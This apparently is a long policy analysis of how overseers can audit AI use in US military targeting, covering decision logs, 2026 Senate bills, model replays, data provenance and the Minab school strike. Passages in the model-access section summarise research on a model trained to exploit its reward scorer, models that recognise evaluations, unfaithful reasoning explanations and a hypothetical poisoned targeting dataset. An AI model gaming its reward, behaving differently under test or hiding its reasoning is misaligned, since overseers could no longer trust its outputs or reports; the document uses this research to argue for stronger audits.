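Reliance is an awkward test for an overseer who wants to measure influence. Staff who reject a recommendation haven't obviously relied on it, so an agency could keep the records of approved targets and delete the rest. The other two situations should close that gap for Maven, an agency system that staff use for official business. They help less when an officer consults a chatbot and types in the conclusion, since the officer could call the chat a convenience.

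White House records come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made a president's official records public property and governs their release after the presidency ends. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force (*House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law*). Historians sued to preserve White House papers, and a court order that took effect on 26 May required the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply fully with the Act, DRG News (2026) reports. The order also barred them from using disappearing messages for official business without copying an official account. The dispute was still going on in late August,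 when House Democrats announced another court filing defending the Act.

In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about his use of chatbots. They cited reports that in December 2025 he had spent hours in the Oval Office talking to Grok, and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. They also raised the Minab bombing and a near miss in which American forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified. They argued that the prompts Trump and his staff wrote, and the answers they received, are presidential records.

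They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. FedScoop lists the topics as retention policies for AI inputs and outputs, vendor contracts, systems for detecting non-compliance, cybersecurity, control over access to data, and past incidents with chatbots. Even a complete answer would have given them the rules for keeping transcripts but not the transcripts themselves. The injunction may not help much either, because it binds offices and advisers, but DRG News does not list the president among those bound by it, and the reported conversations with Grok were his.

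The letter also shows that targeting logs can miss AI's influence on the decision to use force. Asking a chatbot how a country would react to the capture of its leader may affect whether an operation takes place at all, and staff open a targeting platform only after that decision has been made. To trace this influence, an overseer needs the White House's records as well as the department's.

### What the 2026 bills would require

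Three of the Senate bills on military AI would require record-keeping. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4656, on 2 June. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4682, on 4 June. Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4697, or HALO Act, on 8 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put wording close to Kelly's into section 1647 of its defence authorization bill, which sets defence policy each year.

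| Proposal | Records duty | Who could read the records |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff, section 3(b)(2)(C) | Records "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance" | Cleared department personnel could audit the system's technologies and data sources; six committees would get reports |
| Gillibrand, section 3(c)(6) | "Logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" | Not specified; the two Armed Services Committees would get notices and a yearly briefing |
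| Kelly, section 3(b)(5) | Records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", as far as practicable | Not specified; the defence committees would get classified briefings twice a year |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Nearly the same as Kelly's, also as far as practicable | Not specified in the records clause |

None of these clauses would give anyone outside the department a right to inspect the logs. The strongest reporting duty is Schiff's, which would require the department to write after-action reports on significant uses of AI and send them twice a year to the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees of both chambers. The reports would assess how effective human oversight was and describe incidents that harmed civilians, but the committees couldn't check them against the underlying log entries. Inspectors general and the Government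 Accountability Office have access rights under other laws, but only to records that exist.

The word "post-engagement" also narrows three of the four duties. An engagement is an actual use of force, so a recommendation that staff rejected leads to no post-engagement review, and the department could conclude that it needn't keep the record. Without records of rejected recommendations, an oversight body couldn't calculate an agreement or switch rate. Gillibrand's standard is broader because it would require logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Kelly's bill partly fills the gap with an incident repository, which would cover cases in which an AI capability selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody carried out the strike.

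Schiff's duty has no "as far as practicable" exception, but it may not apply to decision-support systems. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. His definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to human operators", which sounds like Maven. But section 10 exempts systems that aren't weapon systems, and those with the "sole purpose and outcome of identifying potential targets" without human intervention. The department could argue that a platform with no missiles attached is not a weapon system. The bill would also have officials check for "secure logging" before a weapon enters service, but it excuses most semi-autonomous weapons from that check.

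If Schiff's duty did apply, the defence secretary would have to review every covered system already in use and stop using any that he couldn't certify as compliant, including with the duty to keep records. Another section makes the requirement to stop less clear, because it calls for him to justify the "continued fielding" of non-compliant systems.

Gillibrand's bill covers decision-support systems most clearly. It lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the uses that need written approval from a very senior official, who must first confirm that logging is in place. But this approval comes before "operational deployment", and the bill doesn't make clear whether a platform the department already uses, such as Maven, would need it.

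Section 1647 applies to AI capabilities generally, so it avoids the argument about what counts as a weapon. But its approvals would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". A model can go through many updates in that time, and the version entries in the log might be the only evidence of what changed.

"Decision logic", which Schiff, Kelly and section 1647 all require, is easier to record for some kinds of software than for others. Engineers can copy a fixed rule into the log word for word. A learned model's logic is spread across a huge number of numerical weights, and no log entry can summarise it reliably. A language model can write out reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are another output and may not match the process that produced the recommendation. According to Just Security, opaque recommendations make decisions harder to reconstruct afterwards.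 Keeping the inputs, model version and full output meets the requirement more dependably than storing the model's own explanation.

The House's counterpart is section 1524 of its version of the defence bill, which the House Armed Services Committee approved on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for stronger rules, reads the House draft as updating the department's policies on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems without strengthening human oversight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also calls the House version "sparer". A duty to keep records, and any rule about who may read them, is therefore more likely to come from the Senate's text,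 though the Arms Control Association describes the path of the Senate's rules as uncertain.

Congress had not enacted any of this by early December 2026. Negotiators from the two chambers were still reconciling their defence bills, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that they might release the result that week. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether section 1647 survived. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the outcome of this one as unusually uncertain, with disputes over spending and Iran. The separate Senate bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities, whose leaders have promised intense oversight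 of the department.

### Storage, bandwidth and candour

Most entries in a full log would take up little space, although size is the first practical objection to keeping one. If each of the 13,000 strikes on Iran had followed 50 recommendations, the log would hold 650,000 entries. At five megabytes each, enough for the text, a screenshot and a few image extracts, the entries would take up 3.25 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

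Video takes the most storage. An hour of drone footage at five megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so a fleet that films 1,000 hours a day would add 2.25 terabytes every day. A force could keep the footage behind each recommendation and delete the rest on its normal schedule. But it would lose most of the footage in which the software missed something, so it should also keep a random sample of the rest.

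Bandwidth matters more for units in the field. Over a radio link of 100 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte text entry takes four seconds to send, but a five-megabyte entry with images takes nearly seven minutes, and the unit may need the link to call for help. The device can store the entry and send it later, text first, though some entries will be lost when an enemy destroys or captures the device before it connects. Requiring records "as far as practicable" is therefore reasonable for field entries, but not for a headquarters with a permanent connection, where staff do much of the work of developing and ranking targets. A force that can't keep an entry should record the gap and its cause, so that examiners can tell whether a radio was jammed or a file was deleted.

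The objection about candour is harder to answer, because officers who know that investigators may read their reasons will write for the investigators. They may enter "reviewed all available intelligence" every time, or reject good recommendations to look independent, as people did in the experiment on image concerns. Writing reasons would also take staff time. At 15 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 targets a day would take about four hours, or 25 minutes for each of ten teams.

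Much of the log avoids this problem because software can automatically record the version, the ranking, the screen, the files opened and the times. Only the reasons and the legal advice depend on what people choose to write down, so examiners should treat both as weaker evidence than the automatic entries.

Kelly's bill contains a partial remedy for incidents. It would model the repository on aviation safety reporting, and the American scheme for pilots gives some protection from penalties to those who report their own mistakes. Similar protection could encourage officers to report near misses that no log would flag, such as almost approving a strike on the wrong building. It can't extend to the decision log, because an investigator asking why people died needs to know who approved the strike. Some officers will still write defensively in the log, and examiners can look for signs of it. If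 hundreds of entries from one shift give the same reason in the same words, the staff had probably stopped considering each case.

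## Access to the model and its test results

An overseer can ask for a decision log only after learning that the system exists. Maven is well known, but a targeting cell may use a small model that few people outside the unit know about. Overseers usually look for such systems in an inventory, a regularly updated list of an agency's AI uses.

### Inventories and National Security Memorandum 25

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires American civilian agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to name each system's vendor, describe its outputs and give the date it went into service. For high-impact uses in full operation, they must also report whether they tested the AI beforehand and whether anyone reviewed it independently. They may keep some entries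 off the public list, but not to conceal inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The rules exempt the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding forces.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 filled part of that gap in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under the memorandum, required defence and intelligence agencies to compile a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI uses. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and benefits, its risks and how the agency was managing them. The inventory went to the president's national security adviser but not to Congress or an inspector general. Agencies had to publish how many waivers they had granted from the framework's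 safety practices, but not the inventory.

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to human rights or safety. Officials therefore had to judge the AI's influence before they could decide whether to list the use. A unit that believed its officers always decided for themselves could leave the software that supplied all their options off the list. The framework presumed high impact for some uses, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, but its examples did not include ranking buildings as targets.

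One rule barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

President Trump revoked the memorandum on 5 June 2026 through Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded its "associated guidance", including the framework. The Iran war had begun about 14 weeks earlier, so the rule on casualty estimates formally applied to the war's first strikes, including the one on the school in Minab. If AI contributed to any of those estimates, investigators can still ask for the tests that the rule called for. But the rule doesn't show that anyone ran them, and the framework gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

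NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements". The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include an inventory, so the new policy could too, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention one. It also doesn't name any recipient of reports outside the executive branch. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz describe the memorandum as part of an agenda that has sought to roll back Biden-era oversight requirements.

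Congress has created a team whose work may provide a partial inventory of military AI systems. Under section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, the team must assess every "major" AI system in the Department of Defense by January 2028 and brief the defence committees as it reaches its milestones (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). To do this, it will almost certainly have to list the systems first. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users. A specialised model with 40 users does not, even if each of them handles 25 recommendations a day, which adds up to 365,000 a year. Basumallik and colleagues also note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

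Congress also receives yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and written notice within 30 days whenever the department waives its review rules for such a weapon. Neither requirement is aimed at software that only recommends targets.

### What examiners need to know about a model

The version entry in a decision log identifies the model and settings behind a recommendation. To understand how the model behaves with those settings, examiners also need documents that the programme office or the contractor usually holds.

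| Item | What it covers | What examiners can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The model's weights, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Confirm that the copy they examine is the one that was running |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on narrower material, such as labelled drone images | Check whether the developer's tests came before or after it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to a language model | Look for instructions that push the output one way, such as "always propose an option" |
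| Thresholds | The scores below which the system shows nothing | Work out how many real targets and false alarms a different setting would have produced |
| Connected tools | Databases, search functions and other models that the system can call on | Separate a model's mistake from a wrong answer that a tool gave it |
| Change history | The date, content and approver of each change | Compare error rates before and after an update |
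| Known failure modes | Conditions in which developers, testers or users have seen the system fail | Find out whether anyone had warning of a mistake before it happened |

Models often fail when the place where a force uses them differs from their training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscapes are so different. The group wants Congress to require a standard model card before the department awards a contract. The card would list the tests already done, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses, which would cover several rows of the table. But staff write system prompts and set thresholds after the award, so the card would soon be out of date unless someone updated it.

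An oversight body should now find it easier to demand the model's change history, because since June NSPM-11 has required agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which the military depends without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies comply, somebody in the government has approved every material change and should have a record of it. But the memorandum doesn't define "materially", and a contractor may consider an update too minor to report even though it reorders a list of targets.

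### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets an examiner query a model and see its outputs, while white-box access also opens its weights and internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues for white-box access. An examiner who sees only outputs finds a failure only by happening to try an input that triggers it, and then has trouble telling which part of the system caused it. An examiner with the weights can compute how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use the result to search for failures systematically. They can also study the model's internal activity, or retrain a copy to bring out abilities that it doesn't normally display.

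*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic that supports this view. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, then gave four teams who hadn't been told this up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Four teams are very few, and because the successful ones had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

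Another weakness of black-box tests is that a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in an operations centre. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

The level of access an overseer needs depends on the review. To find out why a system recommended a particular strike, an examiner mostly has to change the inputs and watch the output, which requires only black-box access to the version that made the recommendation. A review of the whole system has to consider flaws that ordinary queries would not reveal. For example, if an enemy had tampered with the training images so that the software ignored any launcher with a certain mark on its roof, testers without the weights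 would probably never find out, because they would have no reason to try that mark.

White-box access is also hard to use, because a model's weights are billions of numbers and few audit offices employ specialists who can interpret them. Contractors often resist it too, because they treat weights as trade secrets. Casper and colleagues therefore also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. This is probably the best place for most oversight bodies to start, since an auditor with no training in machine learning can read in a memo that the model fails in snow.

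Black-box access can also be of little use if a contractor's engineer types the queries and shows the inspector the answers, because the inspector is then only watching a demonstration. Useful black-box access lets examiners choose their own inputs, run as many as they like, and see the model's scores as well as its labels.

### Replaying a recommendation

In a replay, examiners rerun a past recommendation under controlled conditions, which is the most direct way to find out what drove a system's output. In the invented example from the discussion of decision logs, software labelled a warehouse a missile store, with a score of 0.82. Suppose a language model then read the file on the warehouse and recommended a strike.

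Engineers first load a frozen copy of the model version that ran that night, with its settings, system prompt and tools, onto an isolated machine. They check the copy's fingerprint against the log.

The examiners then run the copied model on the inputs exactly as they stood at 02:14. An image-recognition model should again give the warehouse a score of 0.82, or very close to it. If it gives 0.61, the copy or the inputs differ from the originals, and the examiners have to find the difference before they draw any conclusions.

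The language model needs many test runs because it normally chooses each word partly at random, and its answers can vary even with the random choice turned off. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with the random choice off and got 80 different answers. Their paper, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traces the variation to the server, whose arithmetic changed slightly with the number of other requests it was handling.

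Suppose the examiners run the original file 200 times and the model recommends a strike in 130 runs, or 65%. The true rate is probably between 58% and 72%. The strike recommendation the officer saw was therefore typical, though the same model with the same file would have advised something else in about a third of runs. If the model recommends a strike in only two of the 200 runs, either the officer saw a rare answer or the copy isn't faithful.

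The examiners can then remove one input at a time and run the file another 200 times. Without the satellite image, the model recommends a strike in 60% of runs, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Without an outdated database entry, the rate falls to 20%, so the recommendation depended mostly on that entry. Examiners should also reword the officer's question, since a leading question may have produced the answer.

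Removing items one at a time can mislead when two of them carry the same information. If an analyst's note repeats the old database entry, removing either one may change nothing, and an examiner would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing items in pairs as well solves this with a modest amount of computing. A file with eight items has 28 pairs, so the full test covers the original file, eight single removals and 28 paired removals, or 37 conditions. At 200 runs per condition and 30 seconds per run, one machine would take about 62 hours.

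A replay shows how much the database entry affected the model's recommendation. To learn how much the entry affected the decision, examiners have to combine the replay with evidence about the staff. If staff approve 90% of the targets that the model recommends and 30% of those it doesn't, the chance of approval is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 69%, with the entry and 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3, or 42%, without it. The entry therefore raised the chance of approval by 27 percentage points, assuming that it affected the staff only through the model's recommendation. That assumption would not hold if an officer also read the entry.

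### Why a replay can fail

Random variation only makes a replay slower, but missing parts can spoil it. The contractor may have deleted the old version, or may have run it only on its own servers, so that the department never held a copy. Replacing models quickly makes this more likely, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to speed up adoption of the newest models from several vendors. The memorandum could also help, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off a system the military depends on. An agency that did this by keeping its own working copies could use them for a replay, but one that relied on a contract clause might have no copy to run.

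A replay also needs the original inputs and the results of the model's searches, which may not have been saved. Systems that work through many steps are even harder to replay. If a model takes 20 steps to reach a recommendation, and each has a 95% chance of coming out as it did the first time, the whole sequence will repeat in only about 36% of runs. In a conversation, examiners can replay what the officer typed, but if they alter an input and the model's first answer changes, they can't know what the officer would have asked next.

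When the exact version of the model is no longer available, examiners can run the original inputs through the versions released just before and just after it. If both make the same recommendation, the missing version probably did too. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the missing version itself, and it is of little use if the contractor changed the system substantially between the two releases.

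Asking the model why it recommended a strike is no substitute for this access. If asked months later, the model writes a new answer from whatever information it is given, with no memory of the earlier calculation. An explanation written at the time is better, though still not reliable. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

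Developers have replaced both models since then, and newer ones may do better. To find out, examiners would have to test the model in question by replaying a case with an altered input. Explanations are still useful as leads. If the model wrote that lorries near the warehouse suggested missile deliveries, examiners can run the file again without the lorries.

### Test results and who can read them

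Test reports show how a system performs over many recommendations, while a replay covers only one. But a single percentage is an incomplete measure of performance. For example, Just Security cites early tests in which Maven identified 60% of tanks and did worse than human analysts.

The 60% appears to be the share of real tanks that the software found, which doesn't show how many other vehicles it mistook for tanks. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks, software that finds 60 of them but also flags 1% of the other vehicles would produce 99 false alarms, so 62% of the vehicles it flagged would not be tanks. Software that finds only 50 tanks but flags 0.1% of the other vehicles would produce about ten false alarms, or 17% of the vehicles it flagged. The second program would score worse on the published measure but would put far fewer farmers on a target list.

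Some of the Senate bills on military AI would set testing standards. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require evidence that the error rates of AI systems for the use of force don't exceed those of trained human operators. Maven's early version would have failed that test if a missed tank counts as an error. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and assessments of how people and machines work together. Those assessments matter most for judging influence, because software may perform quite differently when used by a tired analyst than when tested alone. Just Security notes that the broader proposals don't specify what to test, which benchmarks to use or who should do the testing.

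The Department of Defense already has an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for independent tests of systems under realistic conditions, with the kind of people who will use them. According to Defense News, Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The Government Accountability Office warned in June 2026 that the department's drive to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to catch problems before the weapons reached troops.

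By August 2026 the office had also taken its reports off the public internet. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them, including reports that had been public for years. A department official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the collection. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding answers by 26 August. Defense News notes that the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress.

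The official's concern has some basis, since a language model can read decades of test reports in an afternoon and list every weakness they mention. But the old reports were public, and an adversary that wanted them probably copied them then. The restriction mostly affects journalists, researchers and others without department credentials. For an oversight body with its own access, the staff cuts do more harm, because a smaller office will test fewer systems and write fewer reports for the body to read.

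Public evidence about the general-purpose models inside military systems has shrunk too. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which carries Associated Press reporting, adds that the centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's reports didn't cover targeting, but an overseer could have used them to check a contractor's description of its own model.

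The administration has also kept its framework for testing frontier models secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary arrangement for the government to review the most capable models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the order allowed officials to classify the benchmarks used to decide which models the arrangement covers, and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Officials finished the framework around 1 August and had no plans to publish it.

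Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested records on the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to a list of exemptions. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

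The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, that it found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records that officials had to supply. The index lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies identifying the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model. Officials cited national security for both the framework and the messages, and also cited commercial confidentiality for the messages. They claimed legal privilege and the protection of internal deliberations for the draft order.

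The framework concerns the release of models, not their use in war. Its full text would show which dangers the government tests for before companies release models that the military may then adopt, but not how well any model picks targets. The results of those tests would be useful to anyone reviewing a system built on one of those models. The index at least gives a cleared overseer the title and date of the document to ask for, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026.

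## Access to the data behind a recommendation

A model that passes every test can still recommend a strike on a school if its records describe the school as a barracks. Examiners who replay a recommendation therefore need to know the source and age of each input, as well as which model processed it.

Three kinds of data contribute to a recommendation. Training data is the large set of examples, usually with labels such as "missile launcher" or "lorry", that developers use to build a model. Reference data is the maps, target databases, and no-strike lists (places that forces must not attack) that the system looks up as it works. Live inputs are the satellite images, intercepted signals, and intelligence reports that arrive during an operation. A mistake in the training data can distort every recommendation the model makes. A wrong database entry distorts every recommendation about the place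 it describes, and a wrong live report often distorts only one recommendation.

### What examiners can learn from each kind

Examiners should start with the labels in the training data, because the model learns what a target looks like from the labellers' judgments. Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender quoted a source who objected that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The Israeli military rejects the article's account. If the source is right, the software could mark a rescue worker as a militant without malfunctioning, because he would resemble people its developers had labelled as militants.

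A dataset also usually leaves out disagreement among labellers. If three of five call a building a depot and two call it a factory, it is usually recorded as a depot. Examiners who have the individual votes can find the categories that trained people couldn't tell apart, and treat the model's confident answers there with suspicion. The training data for a general-purpose model such as Claude or Grok is far too large for anyone to read, so the smaller fine-tuning set is a better place to start.

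Reference data shows what information staff and software had about a place before the operation began. Examiners need each entry as it stood on the day, along with its earlier versions. They also need the no-strike list and a record of whether the system checked its recommendations against that list or left that to a person.

Examiners can use the live inputs to tell whether anything that arrived before the strike contradicted the stored record. Agencies guard these files most closely because they can expose intelligence sources. Gaps in the inputs also matter. If cloud hid a site on the last three satellite passes, nobody had a recent view of it, and the screen may not have made that obvious.

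### Provenance and the age of a record

Provenance is the recorded origin, date and handling of a piece of data. To see why it matters, suppose that 3% of a country's military buildings change use each year. After ten years, about 26% will have changed. A model that reads images with 99% accuracy will then be right about a building's present use only about 73% of the time if its images are ten years old. Making the model perfect would raise that to 74%, while giving the original model month-old images would raise it to nearly 99%.

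A single date doesn't show how old the information in a record is. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a place name in 2025, the entry may get a 2025 date even though the latest image behind it is from 2015. Provenance should therefore record when someone last observed the site, when someone wrote the entry, and when someone last reviewed it against new evidence. The observation date matters most and is probably the easiest to lose, since every later edit produces a newer date.

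Copying can also make one source look like several. A map label, an analyst's summary and a language model's answer may all repeat one old database entry, so an officer who sees them agree still has only one source. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. With that many inputs, staff can hardly trace a claim to its origin by hand while choosing targets.

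### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval complex, on land that had once been part of it. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't have.

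The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) stated that it had, but the article was summarising press reports of a preliminary inquiry. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that the inquiry found the US "likely responsible". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, went somewhat further on 19 May, when he said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). But on 14 July President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

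Sources also disagree about how many people died. Figures from the first two weeks came from Iranian authorities and were higher than later ones. The National (2026) gave at least 168 dead and called the figure unverified, while House Democrats Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) cited reports of at least 175. ARY News gave 168 students plus 14 teachers, perhaps because it mistook a total death toll for the number of students killed.

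In early April Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Lists that omit the unborn child add up to 155. According to Shalev, independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Bloomberg also reports at least 123 children. The counts of 120 and 123 may differ because one covers pupils and the other covers all children.

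The American government had not confirmed a death toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March. The article quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the reported toll and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. The school evidently taught both boys and girls, since the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, though much of the press called it a girls' school.

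### How an old label reached the target list

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who took part in the department's internal inquiry and described a series of small mistakes to Bloomberg. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows bright murals, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the war's first day.

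ARY News, summarising the New York Times, adds that CENTCOM drew up the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The missiles therefore seem to have hit where their operators aimed. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same view in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission said that the American failure to update its targeting databases and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence". It relied on 73 interviews, satellite imagery, photographs, videos and experts. Washington didn't answer any of its three letters, Shalev reports, so the mission almost certainly judged the databases without seeing them.

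The officials also blamed haste and missing staff. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing a target list took minutes with Maven, compared with hours for staff in earlier conflicts. Hegseth had cut the department's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. It is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

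Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale information, though Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the data that goes into Maven, but that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have worked as the contract specified while officers skipped a check they believed it was making.

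Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for anything that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. It may prevent similar mistakes, but Maven now differs from the version that processed the Minab site.

It is therefore unclear how much AI influenced the strike. The wrong label did not come from Maven, and planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. But hours of manual work would have given someone more time to look at a recent image, and staff who expected no help from the software might have checked the site themselves. Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. AI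 may have influenced the Minab strike mainly by leading people to skip a check.

### What the Department of Defense has released

Within two weeks of the strike, more than 100 House Democrats signed the letter from Jacobs and colleagues, which gave Hegseth until 20 March to respond. They asked what role AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, and at what point humans reviewed its work. They also asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified "the accuracy of this target".

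The department could truthfully answer yes to the last question even if an officer had verified the target only by comparing its coordinates with the database entry. It would have been more useful to ask who last looked at a new image of the building, and when. The lawmakers did ask for the department's pre-strike estimate of civilian harm, which would show whether staff thought the building was empty of civilians.

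In March, Hegseth announced the command investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, and said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, though investigators had already interviewed service members involved. That month, Senator Gillibrand and other Democrats demanded the findings within a week.

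By September, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections on 3 November. Officially, the department said the investigation was still going on. It had released no findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

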